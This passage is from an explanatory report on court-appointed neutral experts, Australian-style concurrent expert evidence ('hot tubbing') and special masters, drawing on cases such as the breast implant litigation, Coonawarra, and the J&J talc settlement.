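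The advisers wrote separate reports without seeing each other's drafts. They finished about four months after the search began, and the parties paid about $76,000 for them and Dr. Jones. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally reasoned in ways the field accepts, but Judge Jones found their testimony unreliable and excluded it along with the rest. Several plaintiffs' lawyers complained that he had contradicted his own adviser, but the disagreement at least shows that he did not adopt a neutral expert's views automatically.

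Pointer had rejected a national panel in 1994, when a manufacturer suggested one, because he expected it to be expensive and thought new research would soon limit its value. Two years later the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one because they feared that a string of local panels would end their cases before any jury heard them, and they trusted Pointer to be fair. The manufacturers now objected, although Pointer wondered in his order whether their objection was sincere.

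He appointed six people to find the scientists. They telephoned hundreds of candidates over six months and ruled out anyone who had done research on the implants or publicly taken a side. They spent about half their time screening for conflicts of interest. One candidate said on the phone that he had no conflict, then refused to sign the form and revealed that a manufacturer had recently paid him a five-figure sum to testify. All four of the scientists who eventually served had turned the job down at least once.

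Pointer asked the four scientists, who specialised in immunology, epidemiology, toxicology and rheumatology, whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened certain diseases. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with their answers. The parties sent them more than 35 feet of documents before Pointer urged each side to list its forty most important articles for each expert. The recruiters had told the scientists to expect four to six hours' work a week for about a year, but the process took more than three years.

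In November 1998 they reported that the claim had no reliable scientific basis. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal evidence showed no effect on autoimmune disease. The rheumatologist pointed out that many of the complaints in the studies were common in the general population, and that the studies often did not record whether the complaints began before or after the implant.

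In April 1999 lawyers questioned the four scientists on video for eight days, so that courts around the country could play the testimony at trials. Several of them had expected the report to be their main product and were surprised to face depositions, and two objected to demands for their notes. The plaintiffs' lawyers had discovered that one panel member had asked manufacturers to support a conference on another subject. The scientist had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another, and had accepted $750 for attending a half-day meeting. Pointer found the scientist's work unbiased and refused to dismiss the panel, but he let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask about the payments at length.

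The panel cost about $940,000, most of which came from the federal courts' budget. The parties paid at least another $1.16 million for two lawyers to represent the scientists.

The report affected negotiations before any jury saw the videos. Pointer told Hooper and colleagues in October 1999 that claims of systemic disease had lost value, although cases were settling at about the same rate as before. The Oregon cases settled too, so no appeals court reviewed Jones's ruling. Other judges cited the national report, along with other studies, when they excluded experts who linked implants to systemic disease. One judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge then overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence. Technicians were still editing the videos in March 2001, and by then few cases remained that could use them.

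Both panels' conclusions were consistent with those of later independent reviews, including one by the Institute of Medicine. This is good evidence that the neutrals described the science accurately. But the American College of Rheumatology had already stated in 1995 that studies provided compelling evidence against a link. The implant cases therefore resemble the 90-to-10 row of the table, where a neutral should do well, and are weaker evidence of how a neutral would perform in a divided field.

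### A neutral's view from inside

Judge Posner chose Sidak, an economist, as damages expert in two patent cases. In *Apple v. Motorola*, Posner nominated him more than a year after the suit began. Within three days, Apple objected that Sidak had published views contrary to its position and had written articles with Motorola's expert. Posner called Sidak "eminently qualified" but dropped him, then threatened to question the lawyers and experts in court if they couldn't agree on somebody else. The replacement never filed a report because Posner first excluded both sides' damages evidence and dismissed the case.

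Posner nominated Sidak much earlier in *Brandeis University v. East Side Ovens*, and nobody objected. Posner instructed him to be "beholden to neither party" and to advise on whether the parties' damages experts had done responsible research. Sidak could confer with those experts, with lawyers present if the parties wished. He was to write a short report, give a deposition with Posner presiding, and then explain his opinion to the jury in simple language. Posner at first barred challenges to the reliability of Sidak's work but later amended the instructions to allow them.

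Sidak's report came to 120 pages. His team of economists worked on it full-time for about a month, checking the calculations of all three party experts and running statistical tests that none of the three had tried. He finished it before the hearing on whether to admit the party experts' testimony, in case Posner found it useful. Posner's order didn't mention the report, so Sidak never learned whether it had helped.

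Sidak concludes that courts should appoint neutrals before the parties' experts have settled on their positions. He also thinks that a neutral who narrows the gap between damages estimates will encourage settlements. In *Apple v. Motorola*, the experts' figures differed by a factor of 140, and in *Oracle v. Google* the estimates ran from nothing to $6.1 billion. Sidak expects a neutral's report to cost each side at most about half as much as its own expert's report, though he earns his living as an expert himself. Hooper and colleagues were much more cautious, recommending panels only for extraordinary cases.

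### Who picks the neutral, and other objections

The sampling argument depends on the court drawing its expert at random, but Cecil and Willging found that judges usually appoint people they know or hear about through colleagues. In Oregon, lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in choosing the advisers and knew little about their views.

Judges can meet part of this objection by involving the parties. When New York State challenged Kraft's purchase of Nabisco's cereal business, the court asked both sides for lists of candidates and chose the economist Alfred Kahn from the state's list, although the state then objected to him. A Kansas judge asked each side for a list and appointed someone named on both. An outside body can also suggest names. Posner found his scientific expert in the *Brandeis* case through a programme run by the American Association for the Advancement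 of Science.

Screening creates another problem that better lists won't solve. A court that rejects everyone who has stated an opinion loses the people who know the subject best, and if most of a field has spoken publicly, it also loses most of those who hold the majority view. This happened with Oregon's rheumatologists. The members of the national panel were capable scientists from neighbouring fields who had to learn the implant research as they went. They had the time and money to do so, but an expert in an ordinary lawsuit may not.

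Another objection is that a single expert's testimony can hide disagreement within the field. In the 60-to-40 example, a lone neutral expert would give the minority view 40% of the time. Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement was a sensible response, although several defence lawyers found it unclear and thought it asked scientists to criticise colleagues in a way they normally wouldn't. A judge can also appoint two experts in each specialty, as one member of the national panel would have preferred, but that might have doubled the bill. The cheapest protection is already in Rule 706, which lets the parties call their own experts to say what the neutral expert left out.

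*Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* calls specially appointed experts and panels a "formulaic" solution that ignores the circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers made this complaint more concretely, arguing that companies now pay for so much research that the search for unbiased scientists is hopeless. Pointer answered that accepting this argument would rule out many of the academics best qualified to help. His answer is persuasive about whom to appoint, but it doesn't address the possibility that industry money has shaped the studies a neutral expert reviews.

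A neutral expert may also apply the wrong standard of proof. Pointer told his panel to use the standards of their own fields, which require more certainty than the civil courts' "more likely than not", and one plaintiffs' lawyer thought this was a mistake. A scientist who considers a causal link 60% likely might report that nobody has established it, even though an ordinary plaintiff with those odds should win. The judge can reduce this risk by asking the expert how strong the evidence is instead of whether it is sufficient. The difference in standards probably mattered little in the implant cases, where the epidemiologist found no association.

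The last worry is about what an expert tells the judge in private, since the parties can't correct a mistake they never hear. Cecil and Willging found that judges and appointed experts often talked privately, though usually with the parties' consent. Posner would discuss only administrative matters with Sidak unless the parties' lawyers were present. In Oregon, Dr. Jones carried questions between the advisers and the judge. Even so, when the judge declined to reopen the record to clear up a disputed measurement, one adviser phoned the manufacturer of the laboratory instrument to ask whether the instrument could make such a measurement.

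Written reports and a chance to question the adviser solve most of this problem, and Judge Jones agreed to both after the plaintiffs asked for more protection. But these safeguards also make the adviser almost a witness, which can discourage scientists from serving. The Oregon immunologist was reluctant to face cross-examination. She joined after the judge assured her that he didn't plan to hold a hearing where anyone would question the advisers about their reports, but he held one three days after they submitted them.

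## The case for hearing rival experts together

Hal Sperling, a retired Australian judge, once tried a case that depended on whether a surgeon had left a radioactive substance in a patient's lungs. Two experts testified about the same X-ray. One said the substance was plainly visible, and the other saw nothing unusual. Sperling told the story while discussing a law reform report that favoured single experts.

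Garry Downes, president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, drew the opposite lesson in a speech that the tribunal published (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006). The tribunal was a federal body that reviewed government decisions, such as refusals of veterans' benefits. Downes pointed out that either of the two experts who testified could have been chosen as the single expert, so that choice would have decided the case.

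Downes preferred concurrent evidence, in which both experts testify together. Like an ordinary trial, it keeps the disagreement in view and doesn't require the court to find a neutral expert. It also lets the judge hear each expert respond immediately to the other's reasons. The exchange can bring out a reason that a judge who can't read an X-ray is still able to weigh, such as the presence of the same mark on an image taken before the operation.

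### From the Trade Practices Tribunal to the courts

Australian lawyers disagree about who invented the method. Edmond traces it to experiments in the 1970s. Rares (2017), in *Using the "Hot Tub"*, gives much of the credit to Justice Lockhart, who was president of the Trade Practices Tribunal, which heard competition cases.

One of the earliest accounts of the procedure is Lockhart's decision in *Re Queensland Independent Wholesalers* (1995). Four economists had submitted written statements, and Lockhart wanted to remove them from the adversary process as far as he could. He waited until all the other witnesses had finished. The economists then took the oath in turn, and each explained their opinion on the issues the evidence had raised. Next, each commented on the opinions of the other three. Finally, the lawyers cross-examined them, and could either question one economist at a time or question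 several on one subject before moving to the next. The economists' oral evidence took three and a half hours in total.

By then the method had reached other settings. A New South Wales judge used it in an insurance case in 1985, and by 1992 Sir Laurence Street was using it in arbitrations and had published standard directions for it. The Federal Court of Australia added it to its rules in 1998. Peter McClellan, who became its best-known promoter, made it routine in the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales. It helped that most Australian jurisdictions had effectively abolished civil juries by the late 1980s, so a judge could question four experts at once without worrying about confusing jurors.

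### The Coonawarra case and the steps of a modern hearing

In 2001 Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal reviewed an official committee's decision on the boundary of Coonawarra, one of the country's most prestigious wine regions. The boundary determined who could put the name on a bottle. Many wine businesses took part and planned to call so many experts that the first estimate for the hearing was six months, but it took five weeks, according to Downes (2004) in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal*.

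The tribunal grouped the experts into panels by topic. The first panel had specialists in grape growing, horticulture, water and wine production, and the second included mapmakers, geographers and soil scientists. Historians and marketing experts sat on other panels. Each expert gave a presentation, the panel members challenged one another, the tribunal asked questions, and the lawyers went last.

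The procedure has become more formal since then. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which replaced Downes's tribunal, issued rules that took effect in March 2026. The tribunal first decides whether the case is suitable for a joint session, and is more likely to choose one if the experts come from similar disciplines, have comparable expertise and will address the same questions. It should decide early, and no later than a week before the hearing.

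Every expert must follow a code of conduct. Australian judges began to impose such codes in the late 1990s, after the English judge Lord Woolf complained that experts had become "hired guns". The country's superior courts now share one code, which puts the expert's duty to the court above any duty to the client. Experts must set out their assumptions, reasons and sources in their reports, and say if an opinion is provisional. Under the 2026 rules, they must also disclose any fee that depends on the outcome, and identify and personally check any content they produced with generative AI. If an expert breaks the rules, the tribunal may give the evidence less weight.

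The experts then meet, usually without lawyers. Under the 2026 rules, it is improper to instruct an expert not to agree, or for an expert to accept such an instruction. De Villiers (2016), a member of Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal, describes in *Accessibility to Law* how these meetings work in that state. The experts can run the meeting themselves or the tribunal can appoint a chair, and one of the experts keeps notes. A chair helps most in complicated cases, by setting an agenda and managing strong personalities.

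After the meeting, the experts write their joint report. In Western Australia they usually give it to the tribunal and the parties at the same time, so a party may learn only then that its expert has conceded an important point. After signing it, the experts may not give evidence that contradicts the report. The State Administrative Tribunal's *Expert Conferrals* describes joint reports and joint testimony as standard procedure there.

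Even experts with very different outlooks can write a useful report together. In a case over two Australian zoos' plan to import eight Asian elephants, one witness was head of wildlife at an animal welfare charity and another was director of an association of zoos. They could meet only by telephone, far from the lawyers, but they produced several pages of agreements and disagreements. They agreed about the limits of earlier research on elephant deaths and disagreed about whether importing elephants did any good.

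The disputed points become the agenda for the hearing. The experts take the oath together and sit side by side, sometimes in an empty jury box. In Rares's courtroom they share one microphone, and whoever holds it may speak. Each expert summarises the main issues in their own words, comments on what the others have said and may question them. The judge can ask questions at any point.

The lawyers then take over, naming the topics they want to cover and cross-examining on each in turn. If an opposing expert gives an unhelpful or obscure answer, a lawyer can immediately ask their own expert to respond. Under the 2026 rules, each expert finishes with a short summary, so anyone who felt misrepresented can correct the record.

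### What a joint session can reveal

Experts often disagree because they are working from different assumptions. Each side's lawyers tell their own expert what to assume, and may never ask what the expert would conclude on the other side's assumptions. Rares found as a barrister that differing assumptions often accounted for the whole dispute between experts.

In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)*, the Federal Court had to decide whether a financial adviser had properly assessed the risk that clients would lose their family homes. One expert counted the home among the client's investments, and the other left it out. As they testified together, it became clear that they were answering different questions. The first was measuring the risk to everything the client owned, while the second was asking how likely the other investments were to fail so badly that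 the client would have to sell the home. Once they realised this, they generally agreed about how to analyse each question. A judge who had heard them days apart might have spent a long time deciding which of them was right.

A joint session also makes it harder for an expert to bluff. In ordinary cross-examination, a lawyer who suspects an answer is wrong needs to know enough to ask the next question, and often relies on whispered advice from their own side's expert. In a joint session, that expert can respond directly. This helps judges assess some claims they can't check alone. A judge may not know whether a statistical adjustment was large enough, but can notice when one expert explains why it was too small and the other has no reply.

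These benefits don't depend on experts becoming less partisan. Two experts who each want their own side to win could still reveal their assumptions and expose each other's errors. In a 1999 survey of Australian judges, 35% named bias as the most serious problem with expert evidence, and another 35% named the way lawyers presented or tested it. Joint hearings are more likely to solve the second problem than the first.

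### Who leads the questioning

Hearsay's *How often do Courts hear expert evidence concurrently?* observes that Australian court rules permit joint sessions without prescribing detailed steps, so judges have developed their own versions. English judges have done the same. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, distinguished several forms, some of which appear in no official rules. The table shows the main differences.

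| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-led | The judge takes the experts through an agenda, and the lawyers ask about whatever remains | The English rule since 2013 |
| Counsel-led | The experts make statements and comment on each other, then the lawyers cross-examine them | Lockhart's four economists |
| Hybrid | The lawyers cross-examine each expert separately, then the experts discuss particular issues together | *Harrison v Shepherd Homes* (2011), a dispute about ten properties |
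| Back-to-back | Each expert testifies alone, one immediately after the other | Some English building cases with only one or two expert issues |

The English rule, which Jackson (2016) reproduces in full in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, restricts the lawyers most. The judge asks each expert in turn for an opinion on an issue, then invites the other to comment or ask questions. The lawyers may test the experts' views afterwards but shouldn't return to points already covered, and full cross-examination is generally unnecessary under the rule. The judge can then summarise each expert's position and ask whether the summary is right.

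A judge-led session requires the judge to master the reports beforehand. It also gives the judge a more investigative role, which may worry a party who thinks the judge has already taken a side. Counsel-led sessions depend less on the judge's preparation and keep more of the protection of cross-examination, but a lawyer can use them to return the experts to their usual roles. Back-to-back evidence is the smallest change. It spares the judge from comparing one expert's testimony with testimony given weeks earlier, but the experts still don't have to answer each other.

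Most participants in a survey by the advisory firm KordaMentha (2021) and the Australian Bar Association wanted the judge to be involved but preferred the lawyers to ask questions first.

### Where courts use it now

Joint hearings are most common in Australia, where the Federal Court, the New South Wales courts and many tribunals use them. In the KordaMentha survey of lawyers, judges and experts, 64% said joint hearings had become more frequent over the previous five years. Most respondents had at least 15 years' experience in their jobs, but more than 60% had taken part in fewer than ten joint hearings.

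England added concurrent evidence to its rules in April 2013, after Lord Justice Jackson saw it in Australia and recommended a pilot. *Streetmap v Google* (2016) was the first English competition case to use it. But *Time to empty the tub?* (Locke, 2016) described experience with it in English civil trials as relatively modest.

Courts in New Zealand and Singapore have also used joint sessions, and Rares reports growing interest in Canada. In the United States, *The New Wigmore*, a treatise on evidence, suggests that the method could work in bench trials and preliminary hearings but would be harder to use with juries. Jack Zouhary, a federal judge in Ohio, has written that he hopes to try it in a suitable jury trial. Jurors usually have to pass their questions to the judge, who first asks the lawyers for their views, and this would interrupt a conversation between experts. Arbitration has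 no jury, and many English experts had encountered the method there before the courts adopted it.

### What the surveys found

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal carried out the first systematic study to find out whether a method designed for large commercial cases would work in ordinary disputes about injuries and illness. The study covered only cases in New South Wales where both sides had lawyers and at least one expert. After each case, the tribunal members who heard it answered questions about the length of the hearing, the quality of the evidence and the effect on their decision. The tribunal also surveyed lawyers and experts.

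Downes reported interim results in 2004, when the tribunal had 26 responses from members who had held joint sessions.

| What the members said | Responses out of 26 |
|---|---|
| They were very satisfied (the others were satisfied) | 18 |
| Comparing the experts' evidence was easier | 24 |
| The session improved their decision-making | 24 |
| The experts' evidence was more objective | 21 |
| The experts' evidence was of better quality | 19 |
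| The hearing was shorter than it would otherwise have been | 8 |
| The hearing took the same time | 17 |
| The hearing was longer | 1 |

The tribunal finished the study in November 2005. Members had considered joint sessions in nearly 200 cases and held them in almost 50, all but one of which involved medical evidence about injured workers or veterans. In a second speech (Administrative Appeals Tribunal, 2006), Downes said the data suggested that joint sessions significantly improved decision-making and did not lengthen most hearings. Members, lawyers and experts were generally satisfied.

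The members chose which cases to include, and this probably improved the results. They often rejected a case because the experts had unequal expertise or would discuss different issues. They also had no matching cases to compare with the joint sessions, so a member who said that a hearing was shorter could only guess how long it would otherwise have taken.

England tested the method in Manchester's specialist business and construction courts from 2010, using it only when both sides agreed. Hazel Genn, a professor at University College London, monitored the pilot and published her evaluation in 2013. David Waksman, the judge in charge, described it in a paper that Jackson appended to his lecture. Judges ordered joint sessions for valuers, accountants, engineers and handwriting experts, among others, but most of those cases settled before trial. In the rest, lawyers usually agreed that the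 method had saved time and money without making the trial less fair. But a side that planned to attack an expert's competence or honesty still needed traditional cross-examination.

The Civil Justice Council's working group followed in 2016 with separate surveys for judges, lawyers and experts. It asked why they did or didn't use joint sessions, and whether they thought the sessions achieved their aims. The group publicised the surveys through a legal information service and reached some medical experts through a patient safety charity, so the responses are a useful record of experience but weak evidence of what a typical judge or expert thinks. The group proposed a redrafted rule and new guidance for judges, lawyers and experts, but warned that the method would not suit every case.

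Jackson's own inquiries that year were more informal. One set of construction barristers asked its members about joint sessions and got fifteen replies. Seven barristers were favourable, three were hostile, four expressed no view on whether the method was useful, and one had forgotten that the procedure existed.

Western Australia's State Administrative Tribunal invited 63 people who had appeared before it between 2005 and 2015 to be interviewed, and 53 (84%) took part. Most were expert witnesses, in fields from building to air quality, and a few were lawyers. De Villiers, who did the research, reports that 96% found the pre-hearing meetings helpful or extremely helpful for identifying agreement and narrowing the dispute. About a third thought a meeting might help settle the case. Experts generally felt free to speak and said that seniority and gender made little difference. The high response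 rate makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the results, but the interviewees knew the tribunal was asking about its own procedure, and many could expect to appear before it again.

The KordaMentha survey found that more than 85% of participants considered joint sessions useful and that 90% of judges preferred them to traditional cross-examination. Half of the judges thought the sessions had improved greatly over the previous five years, but only 8% of the experts agreed. KordaMentha, which has its own forensic practice, announced these percentages without saying how many people responded.

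None of these surveys measured accuracy. To do that, researchers would have to compare decisions made after joint and separate testimony in disputes with a known answer, such as a valuation that a later sale confirmed. The 24 of 26 tribunal members who said that a session improved their decision-making may be right, or they may just have felt more confident, as people often do after a clear explanation, whether or not it is correct.

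### Hearing time and total cost

There is better evidence that joint sessions shorten hearings, particularly when there are many experts. In the elephant case, sixteen experts testified in four days. In an English family case about the care of a disabled child, three experts who might have needed two days finished in four hours. Rares describes a dispute over the value of an easement (a right over another person's land). Two valuers put the easement at $20 million to $30 million and two others at roughly $1 million. The four gave evidence in a day and a quarter, and he thinks separate cross-examination would have taken well over six days.

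Each saving is measured against an estimate by someone who favours the method, but the savings are too large and too frequent for wishful thinking to explain them all. Ordinary cases show smaller savings. In the Administrative Appeals Tribunal's interim results, most hearings took as long as members would have expected without the method, and when experts finished sooner they saved two hours at most. Each case had two doctors, so there was less repetition to remove.

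A shorter hearing can still cost the parties more. They have to pay the experts to meet, write the joint report and, in some cases, attend evidence they would otherwise have missed. Suppose that a day in court costs the two sides $30,000 together, and that a joint session saves two days but needs $20,000 of extra preparation. The parties gain $40,000 if the case goes to trial. If it settles after the preparation, and would have settled anyway, they lose $20,000. The average gain is $10,000 per case if half of such cases go to trial, but if only a quarter do, the average is a loss of $5,000.

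The calculation changes if the joint report itself causes a settlement. Downes reported that at least 37 cases chosen for joint sessions ended before one took place, and some members were convinced that the prospect of a session had encouraged the parties to settle. But most civil cases settle anyway, and the study could not show how many of the cases that ended early would otherwise have gone to a hearing.

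Practitioners in New South Wales told Jackson in 2009 that the method saved time and costs. In Edmond's interviews in the same state in 2007 and 2008, a barrister said that neither he nor his colleagues had seen any savings, and an expert said that clients' costs had risen by 150%. Jackson acknowledged that the people he consulted rarely gave figures. The court almost certainly gains from shorter hearings, but whether the parties do depends on the number of experts, how likely the case is to go to trial and how much preparation the judge demands.

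### Edmond's criticisms and the judges' replies

Edmond, a law professor, is the most thorough critic of concurrent evidence. He spent months observing courts in New South Wales and conducted more than fifty interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff. He accepts that joint sessions can help a judge understand the evidence, provided that lawyers can still cross-examine vigorously. He mainly disputes the claim that they make experts less partisan. Peter Heerey, a federal judge, had argued that this tends to happen when an expert leaves the client's team to sit beside a respected colleague. Edmond found little evidence for this, and researchers have since tested it by experiment.

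Edmond thinks that judges rely on an idealised picture of science. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described scientists as sharing norms such as disinterestedness and a readiness to question every claim. Edmond argues that reformers assume experts will follow these norms once the lawyers step back. He cites a study from the early 1970s in which NASA scientists regularly broke them. Some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and clung to favourite theories despite contrary evidence. Leading medical journals don't rely on peer review alone to control bias. They also require authors to disclose their funding and register clinical trials in advance.

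This is a good reason not to expect a meeting of experts to turn into a disinterested search for truth. But judges can defend joint sessions with the weaker claim that an expert will be slower to say something indefensible in front of a person who would notice. Even stubborn scientists may care about being caught. Edmond replies that opposing experts often sit in court during ordinary trials and read each other's reports, so seating them together may not change much. But in a joint session they can also respond to each other.

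Edmond also argues that how experts are chosen matters more than any later pressure on them. A lawyer can find someone who sincerely holds the convenient view, and a code of conduct won't change a sincere opinion. A judge also can't easily tell whether an expert who refuses to concede is obstinate or right. Joint sessions might even make the problem worse, because lawyers who lose control of the questioning have more reason to choose seasoned witnesses who won't give ground. Downes would accept part of this. In more than thirty years he had met very few experts who deliberately shaped their evidence to suit a client, and he didn't object to hired guns as long as their opinions were sustainable. He thought joint sessions were for comparing honest differences, so his case for them holds even if experts remain as partisan as before.

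Private meetings create the opposite danger, that experts will agree too easily. Edmond imagines three neurosurgeons discussing a colleague's alleged negligence with no lawyer or judge present. By agreeing, they could end the lawsuit, avoid cross-examination and protect their profession, and still be paid. Once they have signed a joint report, others can't easily find out how they reached agreement. A compromise may be sensible when town planners disagree about the height of a building, but not when doctors disagree about whether an untreated infection caused a death.

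Rares sees experts' frequent agreement on critical points as proof that they are independent of their clients. Experts could equally agree out of fatigue or professional loyalty, so the number of agreements doesn't show whether they are independent. To prevent bargaining, the Western Australian guidance quoted by De Villiers states that the experts' meeting is not a mediation. Courts could also require reasons for each point of agreement, since they usually ask for reasons only when experts disagree.

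Another worry is that the more confident expert will win. The economist Henry Ergas and Geoffrey Davies, a former Queensland appeals judge, raised it, and a barrister told Edmond that "the force of the personality" might decide the outcome. Rares answers that he knows of no case of this, though he admits that few experts would say publicly that a rival had outperformed them. He adds that judges also form impressions of witnesses who testify alone, and that Australia's highest court has told judges to rely more on documents, established facts and the logic of events.

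*Halverson v Dobler* (2006) shows how hard that advice is to follow. The question was whether a doctor's failure to order a heart test had led to a patient's severe brain damage. The judge, McClellan, praised the joint sessions as productive and efficient. When he weighed the general practitioners' evidence, he was impressed by one who had made reasonable concessions and noted that two others had not always done so. Edmond objects that willingness to concede is not evidence that an opinion is correct. An expert who is right may have less to concede than one who is wrong.

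Some sessions fail. The judge in *Perpetual Trustees Victoria v Ford* (2008) said that the session before him had become an "interdisciplinary brawl". In *Synergy Environmental Planning v Cessnock City Council (No 2)*, the experts disagreed about what they had said at their meetings.

Edmond's last major complaint is that judges designed the reform, promoted it and then pronounced it a success. They also gain most from it, because their hearings are shorter, their decisions are easier to write and they have more control over the evidence, while the parties pay for the extra preparation. The surveys partly support his complaint, since two tribunals studied their own procedures and Jackson was reporting on a reform he had recommended. Edmond has also warned against relying on experts' praise for the reform when they are speaking to the judge. Rares agrees that this calls for caution but doesn't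 think it makes the praise worthless.

In Edmond's interviews, experts generally liked joint sessions, but lawyers tended to dislike them, partly because every judge ran them differently. Some experts welcomed the chance to expose a rival's incompetence in public, while others thought it wrong to challenge a colleague at all. Edmond chose the quotations he published to show views missing from the judges' speeches, so they illustrate the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

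A joint session also does little for a party who can't afford an expert. Edmond asks what a judge should do when a rich party calls several experts against an opponent with one or none, and no version of the procedure solves this problem. The imbalance is most serious in criminal cases, where the state has its own laboratories. A defence expert who meets the prosecution's scientists before trial might reveal a weakness in their work early enough for them to fix it. New South Wales courts have used joint sessions in some criminal trials, but with both sides' consent and without a jury.

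## The case for delegating the question to a special master or science panel

Whatever format the experts testify in, the judge or jury still has to choose between them. Delegation gives the question to someone better placed to answer it, because they know the science or have time to learn it. Supporters see little sense in asking hundreds of juries to guess whether a chemical causes kidney cancer if three epidemiologists can find out.

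### Advice and binding answers

An outsider can advise the tribunal or decide the question for it. Advice may be evidence or a recommended finding, and the tribunal can reject it. A binding decision prevents the parties from reopening the question in that case and, if the terms provide for it, in later ones. Under some intermediate arrangements, the outsider's findings stand unless a judge sees a serious error.

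The choice matters most when thousands of people sue over the same product. Suppose juries answer the general causation question correctly 70% of the time and a panel of scientists does so 95% of the time. In 10,000 separate trials, juries would get about 3,000 wrong. A binding panel would have a 5% chance of getting all 10,000 wrong, for an average of 500. The panel would do better on average, but a mistake would affect every case, and no conflicting verdicts would suggest an error.

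Keeping the panel advisory lets a judge correct it, but only if the judge can recognise an error. Suppose the judge is also right 70% of the time and errs independently of the panel. They would disagree in 32% of cases, and the panel would be right in 89% of those disagreements. A judge who always followed their own view would lose everything gained by appointing the panel. The judge would do better to check things a lawyer can assess, such as whether the scientists answered the right question or had a conflict of interest.

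### What Rule 53 allows

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets federal judges appoint a special master on three grounds. First, the parties can consent to the master's duties. Second, a master can hear evidence and make or recommend findings on issues that a jury won't decide, but only in exceptional conditions or when the case needs an accounting or a difficult calculation of damages. Third, a master can handle matters before or after trial that no available judge in the district could deal with effectively and promptly. Without the parties' consent, therefore, a judge can't use a master to take a factual question away from a jury.

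Before appointing a master, the judge must let the parties comment, and they may suggest candidates. OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53* requires the appointing order to state the master's duties and the limits on the master's authority. The order must also state when the master may talk privately to the judge or a party, what records to keep, how the court will review the work and how the master will be paid. Unless the order provides otherwise, the master can run the proceedings and take evidence.

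When a party objects to a master's findings, the judge must decide the disputed points afresh. The parties can agree, with the court's approval, that the judge will overturn factual findings only for clear error or, in some appointments, that the findings will be final. *Minnesota Court Rules* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) contains the same scheme for that state's courts. The judge always decides objections on points of law afresh.

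Under the American rule, as summarized in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters*, a master's pay comes from the parties or from a fund under the court's control. The judge divides the bill after considering the parties' means and which of them made the master necessary. The government may be immune from paying, according to a guide for judges from the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals.

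### How often judges use masters

Courts rarely appoint special masters. For *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity* (2000), Willging, Hooper and colleagues searched the records of 445,729 federal cases that ended in 1997 and 1998. Judges or parties formally considered a master in about 2.7 cases per 1,000, and judges appointed one in about 60% of those. These figures include court-appointed experts. The rate was low even in the most technical fields, at 21 per 1,000 patent cases and 24 per 1,000 environmental cases.

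Masters settled disputes over documents, addressed technical questions, prepared accounts and checked whether defendants were obeying court orders. About three-quarters of them were lawyers, including some serving or retired judges, so judges usually gained time rather than scientific skill by appointing them. Masters typically charged $200 an hour. Among the twelve appointments with a known total cost, the median was about $63,000, but a quarter cost $315,000 or more.

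Judges generally accepted the masters' reports and only occasionally changed them. All the judges and almost all the lawyers whom Willging and colleagues interviewed thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. But most of them had agreed to the appointment, and an objection made an appointment much less likely. Some lawyers admitted they were reluctant to object when a judge proposed a former law clerk.

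### A master who screens experts

Tens of thousands of women sued Johnson & Johnson in federal court, alleging that its talcum powder had caused their ovarian cancer. Judge Freda Wolfson oversaw the cases in New Jersey from 2016 until she retired in 2023, and in 2020 she ruled on which experts could testify. The rule on expert evidence later changed, and Judge Michael Shipp wanted those rulings re-examined. In June 2025 he appointed Wolfson as special master to do it. She already knew the evidence, so she had much less to read, but she would also be reviewing her own decisions.

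A state judge with similar cases appointed her too. The order, published by New Jersey Courts (2025), records that her law firm represented J&J in unrelated corporate matters and that she had once served as a mock judge for a J&J affiliate. She said the firm had walled her off from its J&J work. Both sides consented, and the order required them to share her fees equally unless they agreed otherwise.

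Wolfson reported on 17 motions in January 2026. The National Law Review's *Significant Talc MDL Expert Rulings* (2026) explains that she considered whether the experts' methods were reliable, not whether their conclusions were correct. She recommended letting the plaintiffs' experts testify that talc can cause ovarian cancer and J&J's experts testify that it cannot. She also recommended excluding claims about heavy metals and fragrances, and a theory that inhaled talc migrates to the ovaries. Her work narrowed the dispute but left the question of causation to a jury.

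J&J's head of litigation told Insurance Journal (2026) that the special master in the talc litigation had failed to review the plaintiffs' studies rigorously. Bloomberg Tax's *Talc Multidistrict Litigation Tests Judges' Gatekeeping Role* raised the same concern about courts that admit doubtful methods and leave juries to evaluate them. A master who screens experts faces the same limit as a judge applying *Daubert*, since both sides' experts may pass.

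The plaintiffs had more trouble with specific causation. At later hearings, one of their cancer specialists said she knew of no way to rule individual risk factors in or out, and another couldn't exclude unknown causes. The Jersey Vindicator reports that the plaintiffs withdrew both experts in June 2026 but later wanted to bring them back. According to TPI Media Group, Wolfson recommended in July excluding an asbestos test that another expert had developed for litigation.

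On 22 July a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles preliminary matters, ordered about 69,000 plaintiffs to explain why their cases should continue without admissible proof of specific causation (Knauth, 2026, *US judge casts doubt on 69,000 cases alleging J&J talc caused cancer*). Five days later J&J announced that it would pay an estimated $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 claims, or roughly $72,000 each. The deal required at least 95% of the claimants to join (Everson, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson commits $5.5bn to end remaining talc litigation*). The screening clearly affected the bargaining, but a settlement can't show whether Wolfson's recommendations were right.

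### Masters who decide: the vaccine programme

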